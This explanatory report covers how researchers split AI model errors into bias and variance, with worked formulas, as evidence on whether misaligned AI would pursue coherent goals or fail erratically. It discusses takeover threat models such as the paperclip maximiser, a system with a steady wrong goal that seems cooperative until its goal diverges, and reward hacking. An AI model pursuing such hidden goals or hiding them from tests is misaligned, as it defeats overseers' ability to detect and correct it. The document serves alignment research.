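# Bias and Variance in AI Model Errors as Evidence About Coherent Goals

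## Consistent and inconsistent failure in AI systems

An AI model that fails at a task may fail the same way on every attempt, or a different way each time. Suppose two language models each answer one multiple-choice question 30 times, and the correct option is B. The first model picks C in all 30 attempts. The second picks A eleven times, C ten times and D nine times. Both score zero, so their accuracy doesn't show that only the first model's errors are consistent. Since 2023 some AI safety researchers have treated this difference as evidence about whether advanced AI systems, when they go wrong, will steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended or behave erratically.

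Both consistent and inconsistent failures appear in real data. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models, with 50 answers per question. Some questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. On several of these, everyone who ran the question got the same wrong letter in all 50 attempts, even though participants had written their own prompts and used different models in the family. Other questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Errors on these were often dispersed, with no single wrong number recurring and many responses containing no readable answer. The format explains part of this contrast, since wrong answers can vary much less among four options than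 among a thousand numbers. Ding also warns that a few GPQA questions look ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so not every repeated "error" is the model's.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, divided model errors into self-consistent and inconsistent ones. They drew 15 random answers to each question and compared them with the answer the model gives with randomness turned off. They called an error self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same wrong thing, so a single different answer made it inconsistent. Bias and variance describe the same difference as a matter of degree.

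### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. The model itself stays the same between attempts, but the draws vary, and an early draw can determine the direction of the rest of the answer.

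A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At low temperatures the model favours the most likely tokens more heavily, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one, which makes the attempts nearly identical. Ding's participants worked at a temperature of 1.0 and Tan and colleagues at 0.5, so their counts of repeated answers reflect the setting as well as the models and cannot be compared directly. Some models hardly vary under the conditions researchers test. In an experiment on legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer to all 12 identical requests on each of 30 items, whether or not the answer was right.

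The prompt, the text the model receives, is a second source of variation. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested a question that had circulated online as a trap for chatbots. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question 20 times with each of several prompts. Given only the question, the model recommended driving in none of the 20 attempts. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home, the model answered correctly 6 times out of 20. With a prompt that made it write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it answered correctly 17 times out of 20.

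In all 17 successes, the model's written-out answer described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it framed the task around the person. The prompt was the same every time, so this framing varied by chance. It appeared in one sentence near the start of the response and matched the outcome in every case. The percentages are rough because they come from a few attempts at a single question. But the results show that a model can fail consistently under one prompt and only occasionally under another, so a claim about consistent failure always needs to specify the prompt.

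Even the order of the options affects models' answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer kept the same content across the orderings in only 56% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's did in 35%. Some of the agreement on a letter therefore came from the option's position rather than its content. One remedy is to vary the wording. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether models' probability estimates obey a basic law of probability, puts some of its questions in three wordings. It treats error that changes with the wording as noise, and error that persists across all three wordings as a real inconsistency in the model's judgments.

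Reasoning models and agents work through many steps, which gives random variation more opportunities to affect the result. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, often thousands of tokens of working, false starts and checks. Spending more computing power on each answer in this way is called inference-time scaling, and Computer Weekly, covering the International AI Safety Report 2026, listed it as a source of the previous year's gains in capability. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It issues a command, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result from the software, and then chooses its next action. One attempt by an agent is the whole run, from the first instruction to the state in which it leaves the task. More steps create more points at which two attempts can diverge, but also more chances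 to notice and repair a mistake, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

### Bias and variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that remains after averaging repeated attempts at the same task, and variance is the part that comes from single attempts differing from their average. For example, two faulty thermometers stand in water at exactly 20 degrees. The first reads 23 every time, and the second reads 16, 25, 19 and then 20. Averaging many readings removes the second thermometer's error, because its readings average 20, but leaves the first's unchanged. The variance share is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when every attempt fails identically, to 1, when the attempts are right on average and wrong only because they vary around the correct answer.

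Most failures involve both bias and variance. The second model in the example at the beginning picked A, C and D about equally often, so its answers vary. But it never picked B, the correct answer, and averaging more of its answers would not produce B. Its error therefore has a large bias component even though no single wrong answer dominates. A model that is "inconsistent" in the everyday sense does not necessarily have a high variance share.

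Bias and variance have a different meaning here than in statistics and machine learning textbooks, where they describe a method of training. The textbook variance is how much models of the same kind would disagree if they were trained on different samples of data, or on the same data in a different order. A very simple model tends to be wrong in the same way whatever data it was trained on (high bias), while a very flexible one may follow the accidents of its particular data (high variance). In research on AI failures, the trained model stays fixed, and the variation is between its attempts.

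Variance can be high in the textbook sense and zero in the sense used here. Suppose a company trains a model twice, and each resulting model always gives the same wrong answer, but the two models' answers differ. The textbook variance is high because retraining changes the answer, while the variance across attempts is zero for both models because each always repeats its own answer. Low variance across attempts therefore doesn't establish whether another round of training would have produced the same fault.

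### Wrong goals and accidents

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The best-known worry is that developers will build a system far more capable than any person and give it an objective slightly different from what people want, and that the system will pursue this objective so effectively that the difference becomes a disaster. In the standard example, a company tells a machine to maximise paperclip production, and the machine overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories to make as many as possible.

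In the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this story assumes the machine is coherent as well as intelligent, meaning that all its behavior serves one well-defined goal. He doubted that intelligence brings coherence. Humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they are, in his phrase, a hot mess, with goals that conflict and change. He also observed that when language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions, and that small differences in phrasing or random sampling often change the result. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. As a first check, he ran a small survey with the help of 14 scientists he knew. The entities that some raters ranked as more intelligent tended to be those that other raters ranked as less coherent.

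A footnote to the essay put the idea in terms of bias and variance. The errors of a very capable system should be mostly bias if the paperclip story is right, because the system would reliably pursue some other goal, and mostly variance if the hot mess theory is right.

Whether an AI system fails consistently or erratically affects which precautions make sense. A system with a steady wrong goal may seem cooperative while that goal and the intended one call for the same actions, and Sohl-Dickstein's concern is that it would act against people only when the two diverge. Tests before that point might find nothing. Having a second copy of the system check the first would help little if both had the same goal. Erratic behavior should be visible at every stage of development, and engineers have familiar ways of coping with unreliable parts, such as comparing several attempts or limiting the damage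 any single action can do. Sohl-Dickstein likened the risks of erratic failures to those of industrial accidents and misinformation, and associated the risk to human existence only with coherent failures.

A consistent misunderstanding can produce a consistent error, so bias alone does not show that a model is pursuing a goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the bare car wash question 20 times out of 20, but nobody supposes that it had a goal of making drivers walk. Jo attributes most of the failures to a shortcut in which the model treated the question as one about distance, and 100 meters is a short walk.

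### The 2026 study

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), is the main attempt to measure this. The other three authors are Henry Sleight, Ethan Perez and Sohl-Dickstein, who was by then at Anthropic. They did the research in the summer of 2025, in the first round of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The paper was a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. The team tested reasoning models that were at or near the frontier at the time: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the openly available Qwen3 family. The findings describe models of that generation.

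Besides GPQA, the tasks included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and SWE-bench, in which an agent must resolve real reported issues in open-source software and automatic tests check its code. The team also asked models about their attitudes to topics such as their own survival, and trained its own small models on an artificial task. All of these have a well-defined target, which is needed to measure error and split it into bias and variance.

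Hägele and colleagues call the variance share of error "incoherence". Their main claim is that, as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". The relation between incoherence and model size was mixed. They infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that no one trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They make an exception for bad goals that developers train into a system by mistake through goal misspecification, where the training objective differs from what the developers wanted. A model that exploits this difference to score well is reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues think both problems deserve relatively more attention if their reading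 is correct.

Critics have mostly disputed the interpretation of the results. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the variance share rises with task length but rejects the conclusions about goals drawn from it. It also objects that the term "incoherence" shifts between a technical ratio and its ordinary meaning. In the comments, one of the researchers conceded part of this, writing that the team had measured only whether errors agree across samples and that other kinds of coherence also matter for alignment. The team later adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence". In a further reply, the team defended its main inference that if a model's errors are nearly all variance, any goal the model pursues without having been trained to is unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time.

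## Computing bias and variance from repeated answers

To compute a variance share, researchers draw many samples (complete attempts) from one model on one question and average them. The bias is the average's distance from the right answer, and the variance is the samples' scatter around the average. The result can change considerably depending on what researchers vary between samples and how they measure distance.

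### Drawing the samples

Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they varied the prompt as well as the random draws. They used few-shot prompts, which show the model a few example questions before the real one. For each question, they randomly chose 10 sets of examples and ran the model three times with each set. They limited MMLU to 100 questions per subject to save computing time.

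In the other tests of language models, the prompt stayed fixed. The team took questions about models' attitudes from the Model-Written Evals collection and sent each one 30 times. For coding, they ran each agent 30 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per run. The variance on these tests comes only from random draws. If a model makes a mistake every time under the chosen prompt but never under another wording, the mistake counts entirely as bias.

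### Squared error and the Brier score

The split is simplest when the answer is a number. Let $t$ be the target, $x_1,\dots,x_K$ the $K$ samples and $\bar{x}$ their average. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(x_k-t)^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(\bar{x}-t)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(x_k-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

This works because each sample's distance from the target is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the target. Squaring that sum and averaging over the samples gives the variance, the bias and a cross term, which is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. Here "bias" means the squared distance between the average and the target, which many authors call "bias squared". Of the two thermometers described earlier, the one that always reads 3 degrees too high has a bias of 9 and no variance, and the erratic one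 has no bias and a variance of 10.5.

A multiple-choice answer becomes numerical if each option gets its own number. With four options, the answer B is the list (0, 1, 0, 0), and so is the target if B is correct. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If $f_k(c)$ is the number that sample $k$ gives to option $c$, $y(c)$ the target and $\bar{f}(c)$ the ordinary average over samples, the split has the same form:

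$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{c}\big(f_k(c)-y(c)\big)^2=\sum_{c}\big(\bar{f}(c)-y(c)\big)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{c}\big(f_k(c)-\bar{f}(c)\big)^2$$

Suppose the correct answer to a question is B, and a model that answers it 30 times picks A 18 times, B 6 times, C 6 times and D never. The average answer is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). Its squared distance from the target, (0, 1, 0, 0), is 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.04 + 0, so the bias is 1.04. Each wrong answer has a Brier score of 2, because it misses on two options, and 80% of the samples are wrong, so the total error is 1.60. The remaining 0.56 is variance, and the variance share is 0.56 / 1.60 = 0.35.

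The full textbook formula has a third term for noise in the target. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which assumes that every answer key is right. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears to have a large bias. Ding suspected that a few GPQA keys were wrong.

### Cross-entropy and the geometric mean

For multiple-choice questions the team's main measure is cross-entropy, the quantity that language models are trained to reduce. The cross-entropy error of a sample is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct option. It is zero if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. (The formula as printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, which would make every error negative.) The split uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities $q$ lies from another set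 $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{c}p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

With $c^*$ as the correct option, the decomposition is

$$\underbrace{-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\ln f_k(c^*)}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\tilde{f})}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{f}\,\|\,f_k)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The average $\tilde{f}$ is a normalized geometric mean. To compute it, one averages the logarithms of each option's probabilities, turns the results back into ordinary numbers, and divides by their sum $Z$ so that they add up to 1:

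$$\tilde{f}(c)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\ln f_k(c)\Big),\qquad Z=\sum_{c}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\ln f_k(c)\Big)$$

Substituting this average into the formula gives a variance of $-\ln Z$, and the bias is the rest of the error. If all samples agree, $Z$ is 1 and the variance is zero. The more they disagree, the smaller $Z$ becomes.

Squared error and KL divergence both belong to a family called Bregman divergences. Each is built from a bowl-shaped function $F$, and the divergence of $x$ from $y$ is the height of $F$ at $y$ above the tangent drawn at $x$. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025, first circulated in 2013) proved that error splits into bias and variance for the whole family. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explained the form of the average. The split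 again leaves a cross term, which vanishes only if one averages the slopes of $F$ at the samples instead of the samples themselves. For squared error the slope is proportional to the sample, so the ordinary average is correct. For KL divergence the slope is a logarithm plus a constant, and averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean instead.

Zeros are a problem for a geometric mean because it averages logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A sample that consists of one letter gives every other option a probability of zero. The cross-entropy of such an all-or-nothing prediction is therefore infinite whenever the prediction is wrong, as Heskes (2025) notes in *Bias-variance decompositions*. Hägele and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the probabilities, adding $10^{-12}$ to each and rescaling. The cross-entropy for a wrong letter is then $-\ln 10^{-12}$, or about 27.6.

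In the worked example, 80% of the answers are wrong, so the total error is 0.8 × 27.6 = 22.1. Option A is not the answer in 40% of the samples, so its average logarithm is −0.4 × 27.6 = −11.05. The average is −22.1 for B and C and −27.6 for D. The gaps between these averages are on a log scale, so after normalization A has nearly all the probability and B, the correct answer, has about 0.000016. The variance $-\ln Z$ is 11.05, the bias is also 11.05, and the variance share is 0.50.

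For answers that are single letters there is a shortcut. If $p_{\text{mode}}$ is the frequency of the modal answer (the most frequent one) and $p_{\text{correct}}$ that of the correct answer, then

$$\text{KL variance share}\approx\frac{1-p_{\text{mode}}}{1-p_{\text{correct}}}$$

This is the number of samples that differ from the modal answer divided by the number that are wrong, here 12/24. The smoothing constant almost cancels out. If the modal answer is correct, the two numbers are equal, and almost all of the error is variance under the KL measure.

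The two measures can disagree by much more than this. The inconsistent model at the start of the report, which spread its 30 answers almost evenly over the three wrong options, has a Brier variance share of 0.33 and a KL variance share of 0.62. Hägele and colleagues found the same trends with both measures, but whether most of the error is variance can depend on which measure is used.

### Why 0/1 error does not add up

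The most natural error measure simply counts an answer as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proposed a split for it that takes the modal answer as the average. The bias is 0 if the modal answer is correct and 1 if it isn't, and the variance is the fraction of samples that differ from it. For one question,

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}+a\cdot\text{variance}$$

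The factor $a$ is 1 when the modal answer is correct, because every sample that differs from it is then wrong. When the modal answer is wrong, some of the differing samples are correct, and $a$ is negative. Hägele and colleagues give its value as 1 or −1, which is right for questions with two options. With more options, a sample that differs from a wrong modal answer may also be wrong. Domingos proved that $a$ is then minus the probability that a sample is correct given that it differs from the modal answer. In the worked example, half of the 12 differing samples are correct, so $a$ is −0.5 and the error is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is the correct value. Using $a=-1$ would give 0.6.

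The factor changes from question to question, so adding up bias and variance over a whole test does not give the total error. Suppose 60% of the answers to a second question are correct, which gives it a bias of 0, a variance of 0.4 and an error of 0.4. The two questions together have an error of 1.2, but their biases and variances sum to 1.8. For 0/1 error, Hägele and colleagues therefore report bias and variance separately and do not compute a variance share.

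Redefining bias and variance would not fix this problem. Heskes calls a decomposition clean if the variance does not depend on the target, the bias depends on the samples only through their average, and the terms sum to the expected error. He proved that among continuous error measures that are zero only for an exact match, only Bregman divergences have a clean decomposition, up to a reversible change of variables. Counting right and wrong answers is not one of these measures, and neither is the absolute difference between two numbers.

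| Measure, applied to the worked example | Average answer | Error | Bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.6 on A, 0.2 on B, 0.2 on C | 1.60 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Cross-entropy (KL) | almost 1 on A | 22.1 | 11.05 | 11.05 | 0.50 |
| 0/1 error | A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | not defined |

### From one question to a whole test

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors:

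$$\text{variance share}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

This differs from averaging the shares of single questions. Suppose a test consists of the worked example and an easy question that the model gets right 29 times out of 30. The easy question has a Brier error of 0.067, nearly all of it variance, so its variance share is 0.97. The two questions' shares average 0.66, but the formula gives 0.37 because the easy question contributes so little error. A group's variance share therefore mostly reflects the questions on which the model does badly.

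### Stated probabilities, unit tests and embeddings

A single-letter answer does not show how likely a model rates each option. If a model assigns A a 60% probability and chooses it 60% of the time, its answers vary even though its probabilities stay the same. Hägele and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini for a probability for each option, and based their main multiple-choice results for these models on those probabilities. The Qwen3 models answered with letters.

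The answer format can greatly change the measured variance. A model that states (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) in all 30 samples of the worked example has a variance of zero instead of 0.56, and its Brier error is 1.04, the same as the bias from before. Any variance in this format comes from the model changing its stated probabilities between attempts. Format errors were rare. o3-mini made none, Claude Sonnet 4 made them in at most 0.04% of responses, and o4-mini made them in 0.9% to 1.8%, depending on its reasoning budget. The team reports qualitatively similar behavior with letters and with probabilities.

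Stated probabilities make the smoothing constant more important, though. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 1% has a cross-entropy error of 4.6, while one that writes 0 has an error of 27.6, even though the two answers may reflect little difference in confidence. If 29 of 30 samples give the correct option 20% and the other gives it 0, that one sample produces over a third of the total error. The Brier score barely changes between 1% and 0, which is a good reason to check KL results against it.

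Unreadable answers raise a similar problem. When the older Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models gave no readable answer, the team assigned equal probability to every option. On a four-option question, this gives a cross-entropy error of 1.4, about a twentieth of the error for a wrong letter, and a Brier error of 0.75, compared with 2 for a wrong letter. The rule therefore penalizes unreadable answers much less than wrong ones, particularly under KL, and the team attributes slight differences between the two measures for these models to it.

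For code the target is a full set of passed unit tests, the small programs with which SWE-bench checks each piece of a solution's behavior. Hägele and colleagues record every run as a list of ones and zeros, one for each test, and compare it with a list of all ones. If $T$ is the number of tests for a task, $R$ the number of runs, $y_{r,j}$ the result of test $j$ in run $r$, and $\bar{y}_j$ the fraction of runs that pass it, then

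$$\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(1-y_{r,j})^2=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}(1-\bar{y}_j)^2+\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(y_{r,j}-\bar{y}_j)^2$$

Take a task with four tests. Two pass in every run, one passes in half of the runs and one never passes. The error is 0.375, the bias 0.3125 and the variance 0.0625, so the variance share is 0.17. This "coverage error" is more lenient than the official SWE-bench score, which requires a solution to pass all the tests. It also ignores how the agent approached the task, so two runs with quite different code count as identical if the same tests fail. When a run hits the message or time limit, the team gives every test the result it had before the agent began. All runs that end this way on a task therefore get the same results and look consistent, whatever the agent was doing when it was cut off.

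Open-ended answers have no target. The team removed the answer options from the Model-Written Evals questions, let the models reply freely, and used an OpenAI program to turn each final answer, without the reasoning, into an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The variance is the average squared distance of the 30 lists from their mean. Computing the bias would require the embedding of a correct answer, which doesn't exist for a question about whether a model minds being switched off. Without the bias, the total error and the variance's share of it can't be computed either, so these results measure only how much the answers spread. Wording can also affect an embedding, so some of this spread may come from answers that mean nearly the same thing.

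### Why small samples understate variance

The average of 30 samples only estimates the average a model would produce over thousands of attempts. The samples lie closer to their own average than to the long-run average, because their own average is calculated from them, so the measured spread is too small. With a single sample, the measured spread is zero and the whole error looks like bias.

For squared error the size of this effect is known exactly. With $K$ independent samples, the formulas above understate the variance by a fraction $1/K$ on average and overstate the bias by the same amount, leaving the total error correct. The standard correction is to divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when computing the variance, and to subtract the surplus from the bias:

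$$\hat{V}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}\|f_k-\bar{f}\|^2,\qquad \hat{B}=\|\bar{f}-y\|^2-\frac{\hat{V}}{K}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared differences over the options. If the frequencies in the worked example are the model's true probabilities, uncorrected Brier shares over many such questions would be 0.23 with three samples per question and 0.34 with 30, compared with the correct value of 0.35.

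Averaging over more questions does not remove an error that is in the same direction on every question, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. He tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, treating about 1,000 answers per problem as the truth. He wanted to estimate how much the gap between two models' average scores varies from problem to problem, a small quantity that sampling noise can easily obscure. With five answers per problem and no correction, his estimates were off by about 70%, even when he resampled the problems to make a set of 2,000. Correcting for the small number of answers reduced the error to an acceptable level.

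Hägele and colleagues did not use a correction. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, "there are no unbiased estimators" for the KL and Brier measures as they use them. An estimator is unbiased if it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Their statement seems too pessimistic for the Brier score, which is a squared error, so the standard correction applies to it. Kohavi and Wolpert had already shown in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996) that estimating the terms of their decomposition directly from observed frequencies gives biased results, and had explained how to correct them.

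The literature supports the statement better for KL. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) had an unbiased estimator of variance for squared error but could not find one for cross-entropy. Their measured bias fell and their measured variance rose as they included more separately trained networks. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty when they score forecasts made from a limited number of simulations. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives an exact correction for a logarithmic score, but only for forecasts that follow a normal distribution, which multiple-choice answers do not.

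With single-letter answers, the KL error arises because the most frequent letter in a small sample tends to look more dominant than it is. With three samples per question, the KL share for questions like the worked example would come out at about 0.37 instead of 0.50. Thirty samples nearly remove the error when one letter is clearly the most common, but they remove less of it when several letters are almost equally common.

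To test whether 30 samples were enough, Hägele and colleagues drew 100 per GPQA question from o3-mini and recomputed the measures on random subsets of different sizes. The average bias and variance over all questions settled at around 30 samples, which suggests that 30 are enough for overall levels. Values for single questions did not necessarily settle, because rare answers keep appearing as samples are added. A uniform shortfall would leave trends in the Brier share intact, since it lowers every group's share by the same proportion. The shortfall matters more when groups have different numbers of samples, or when researchers divide the samples of each question. Splitting 30 samples into a shorter and a longer half leaves 15 in each, which doubles the expected shortfall to about 7%.

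### Clustered samples

The $1/K$ rule assumes that the samples are independent, but on GPQA and MMLU three samples share each set of example questions. If the examples influence the answer, samples from the same set resemble one another, and the 30 samples carry less information than 30 independent ones would. In the worst case, the examples determine the answer completely, so there are in effect only 10 samples and the Brier variance is 10% too low instead of 3%.

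For the Brier score, the measured bias and variance can still be corrected. The first step is to average the answers within each of the 10 sets of examples. The variance of these 10 averages, computed with a divisor of 9 and then divided by 10, estimates the uncertainty of the overall average. If the sets were drawn independently, adding this estimate to the measured variance and subtracting it from the measured bias makes both correct on average.

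The 10 sets are nevertheless a strength of the design, because a single set would have hidden part of the variance. Suppose the correct answer is B, but a model always answers C after one set of examples and always answers D after another. A researcher who uses only one set finds a Brier bias of 2 and no variance. Across both sets, the bias is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5. Adlam and colleagues proved that, for every Bregman divergence, including KL, holding a source of randomness fixed raises the expected bias and lowers the expected variance by the same amount. The SWE-bench and Model-Written Evals figures come from fixed prompts, so their variance estimates are lower because they leave out any variance that changing the prompts would add.

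Researchers can also vary only the wording. *Latent Coherence* does this, then averages the variance between wordings over all items and reports the square root as "rewording noise". A model could score high on this measure and low on one that repeats a single wording, or the reverse.

### Noise from the choice of questions

Any result also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Wang, a researcher at Meta, separates this from sampling noise by splitting the variance of a model's scores into two parts:

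$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\text{variance between questions}}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{\text{average variance within a question}}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

Prediction noise resembles the variance discussed so far, but it measures variation in scores instead of answers. A model that alternates between two wrong letters has no prediction noise, because it scores zero every time. Data noise also differs from bias. A model that gets every question wrong in the same way has the largest possible bias but no data noise, because its score is the same on all questions.

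Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions across many tests and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but the balance depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while their total hardly changed. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing the models' results and averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points, and lowering it much further would require more problems.

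The 100-sample check on o3-mini addressed only prediction noise, since the questions stayed the same. A variance share also needs an error bar for the choice of questions, which a researcher can get by resampling whole questions and recomputing the ratio each time. This error bar matters most when a study splits the questions into groups, for example by how long the model reasons. Each group then has fewer questions, and because the share is a ratio of sums, a few questions with very large errors can shift it.

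## What the variance share measures

The variance share depends partly on how often a model fails, not only on how it fails. This is easiest to see on a task with only two outcomes. Suppose a model passes a task with probability $p$. Each pass scores 1, each failure scores 0, and the target is 1. The average score is then $p$, and the formulas for squared error give

$$\text{error}=1-p,\qquad \text{bias}=(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p),\qquad \text{variance share}=p$$

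For a single pass/fail task, the variance share is therefore the pass rate, and it contains no other information.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The model in the last row fails one-fiftieth as often as the model in the first, and nearly all of its error is variance. The bias is the square of the failure rate, so it shrinks faster than the variance as the model improves.

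*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why such a high "incoherence" should reassure anyone. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time on a pass/fail task has almost exactly these values. The post's opposite example is a broken model that gives the same answer to everything. On any task where that answer is wrong, the model's pass rate and variance share are both zero.

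Hägele and colleagues call the share a "comparable measure across error levels", and they write in their blog post that it "disentangles error type and error rate". This is true if bias and variance shrink by the same factor, because their ratio then stays the same. On a pass/fail task, they cannot shrink by the same factor. When the failure rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the bias falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but the variance only falls from 0.16 to 0.09.

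### The chance that a retry succeeds

For a set of pass/fail tasks, the pooled share is

$$\text{variance share}=\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

Each term in the numerator is the probability that a first attempt fails and a second one passes, and each term in the denominator is the probability that the first attempt fails. The share is therefore the probability that a fresh attempt passes a task that the first attempt failed. If the share is 0.3, retrying every failed task once would fix 30% of the failures on average.

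This makes it possible to get the share from a common benchmark score, pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{variance share}=\frac{\text{pass@2}-\text{pass@1}}{1-\text{pass@1}}$$

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks in one attempt and 52.9% within five. Four more attempts would therefore have solved 28% of the tasks it failed the first time (18.5 of 65.6 percentage points). One more attempt cannot solve more of them than four would, so the variance share is at most 0.28. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.35 for Mistral's Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the tasks in one attempt and 76.2% within five. Both agents would have failed again on all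 four further attempts at most of the tasks they failed the first time.

These limits use the official SWE-bench score, which is based on whole tasks. Hägele and colleagues use coverage error, which is based on single unit tests. Their variance share is the probability that a fresh run passes a test that the first run failed, with every task weighted equally. It can be high even if no run solves a whole task, as long as different runs fail different tests.

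### Several wrong answers

On multiple-choice questions, a model can also vary between wrong answers. If it answers with single letters, every wrong answer has a Brier error of 2, so the expected error is $2(1-p_{\text{correct}})$. The variance is the probability that two attempts give different letters. They can differ because exactly one of them is correct, or because both are wrong in different ways. Dividing by the error gives

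$$\text{Brier share}=P(\text{retry correct}\mid\text{first wrong})+\tfrac12 P(\text{retry wrong in another way}\mid\text{first wrong})$$

Suppose a model gives the correct answer half the time and two wrong answers with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.2. After a wrong answer, a retry is correct with probability 0.5 and gives the other wrong answer with probability 0.24. The Brier share is the first probability plus half the second, or 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62.

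The KL share of the same answers is almost 1. To see why, let $L=-\ln 10^{-12}\approx 27.6$, the penalty that the smoothing constant produces for a wrong letter. An option that the model chooses with frequency $p(c)$ gets a log probability of about 0 when chosen and $-L$ otherwise, so its average is $-L(1-p(c))$. The KL variance is $-\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of these averages:

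$$Z=\sum_c e^{-L(1-p(c))}\approx e^{-L(1-p_{\text{mode}})}$$

Because $L$ is large, the modal answer accounts for nearly the whole sum unless another answer is almost as common. The variance is then about $L(1-p_{\text{mode}})$ and the error is $L(1-p_{\text{correct}})$. Their ratio is the earlier shortcut, $(1-p_{\text{mode}})/(1-p_{\text{correct}})$. The modal answer in the example is correct, so the ratio is 1, and the share stays close to 1 whether the model is right 51% or 99% of the time.

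The table compares the measures for several patterns of answers to a four-option question.

| Frequency of the correct answer | Frequencies of the wrong answers | Pass/fail share | Brier share | KL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
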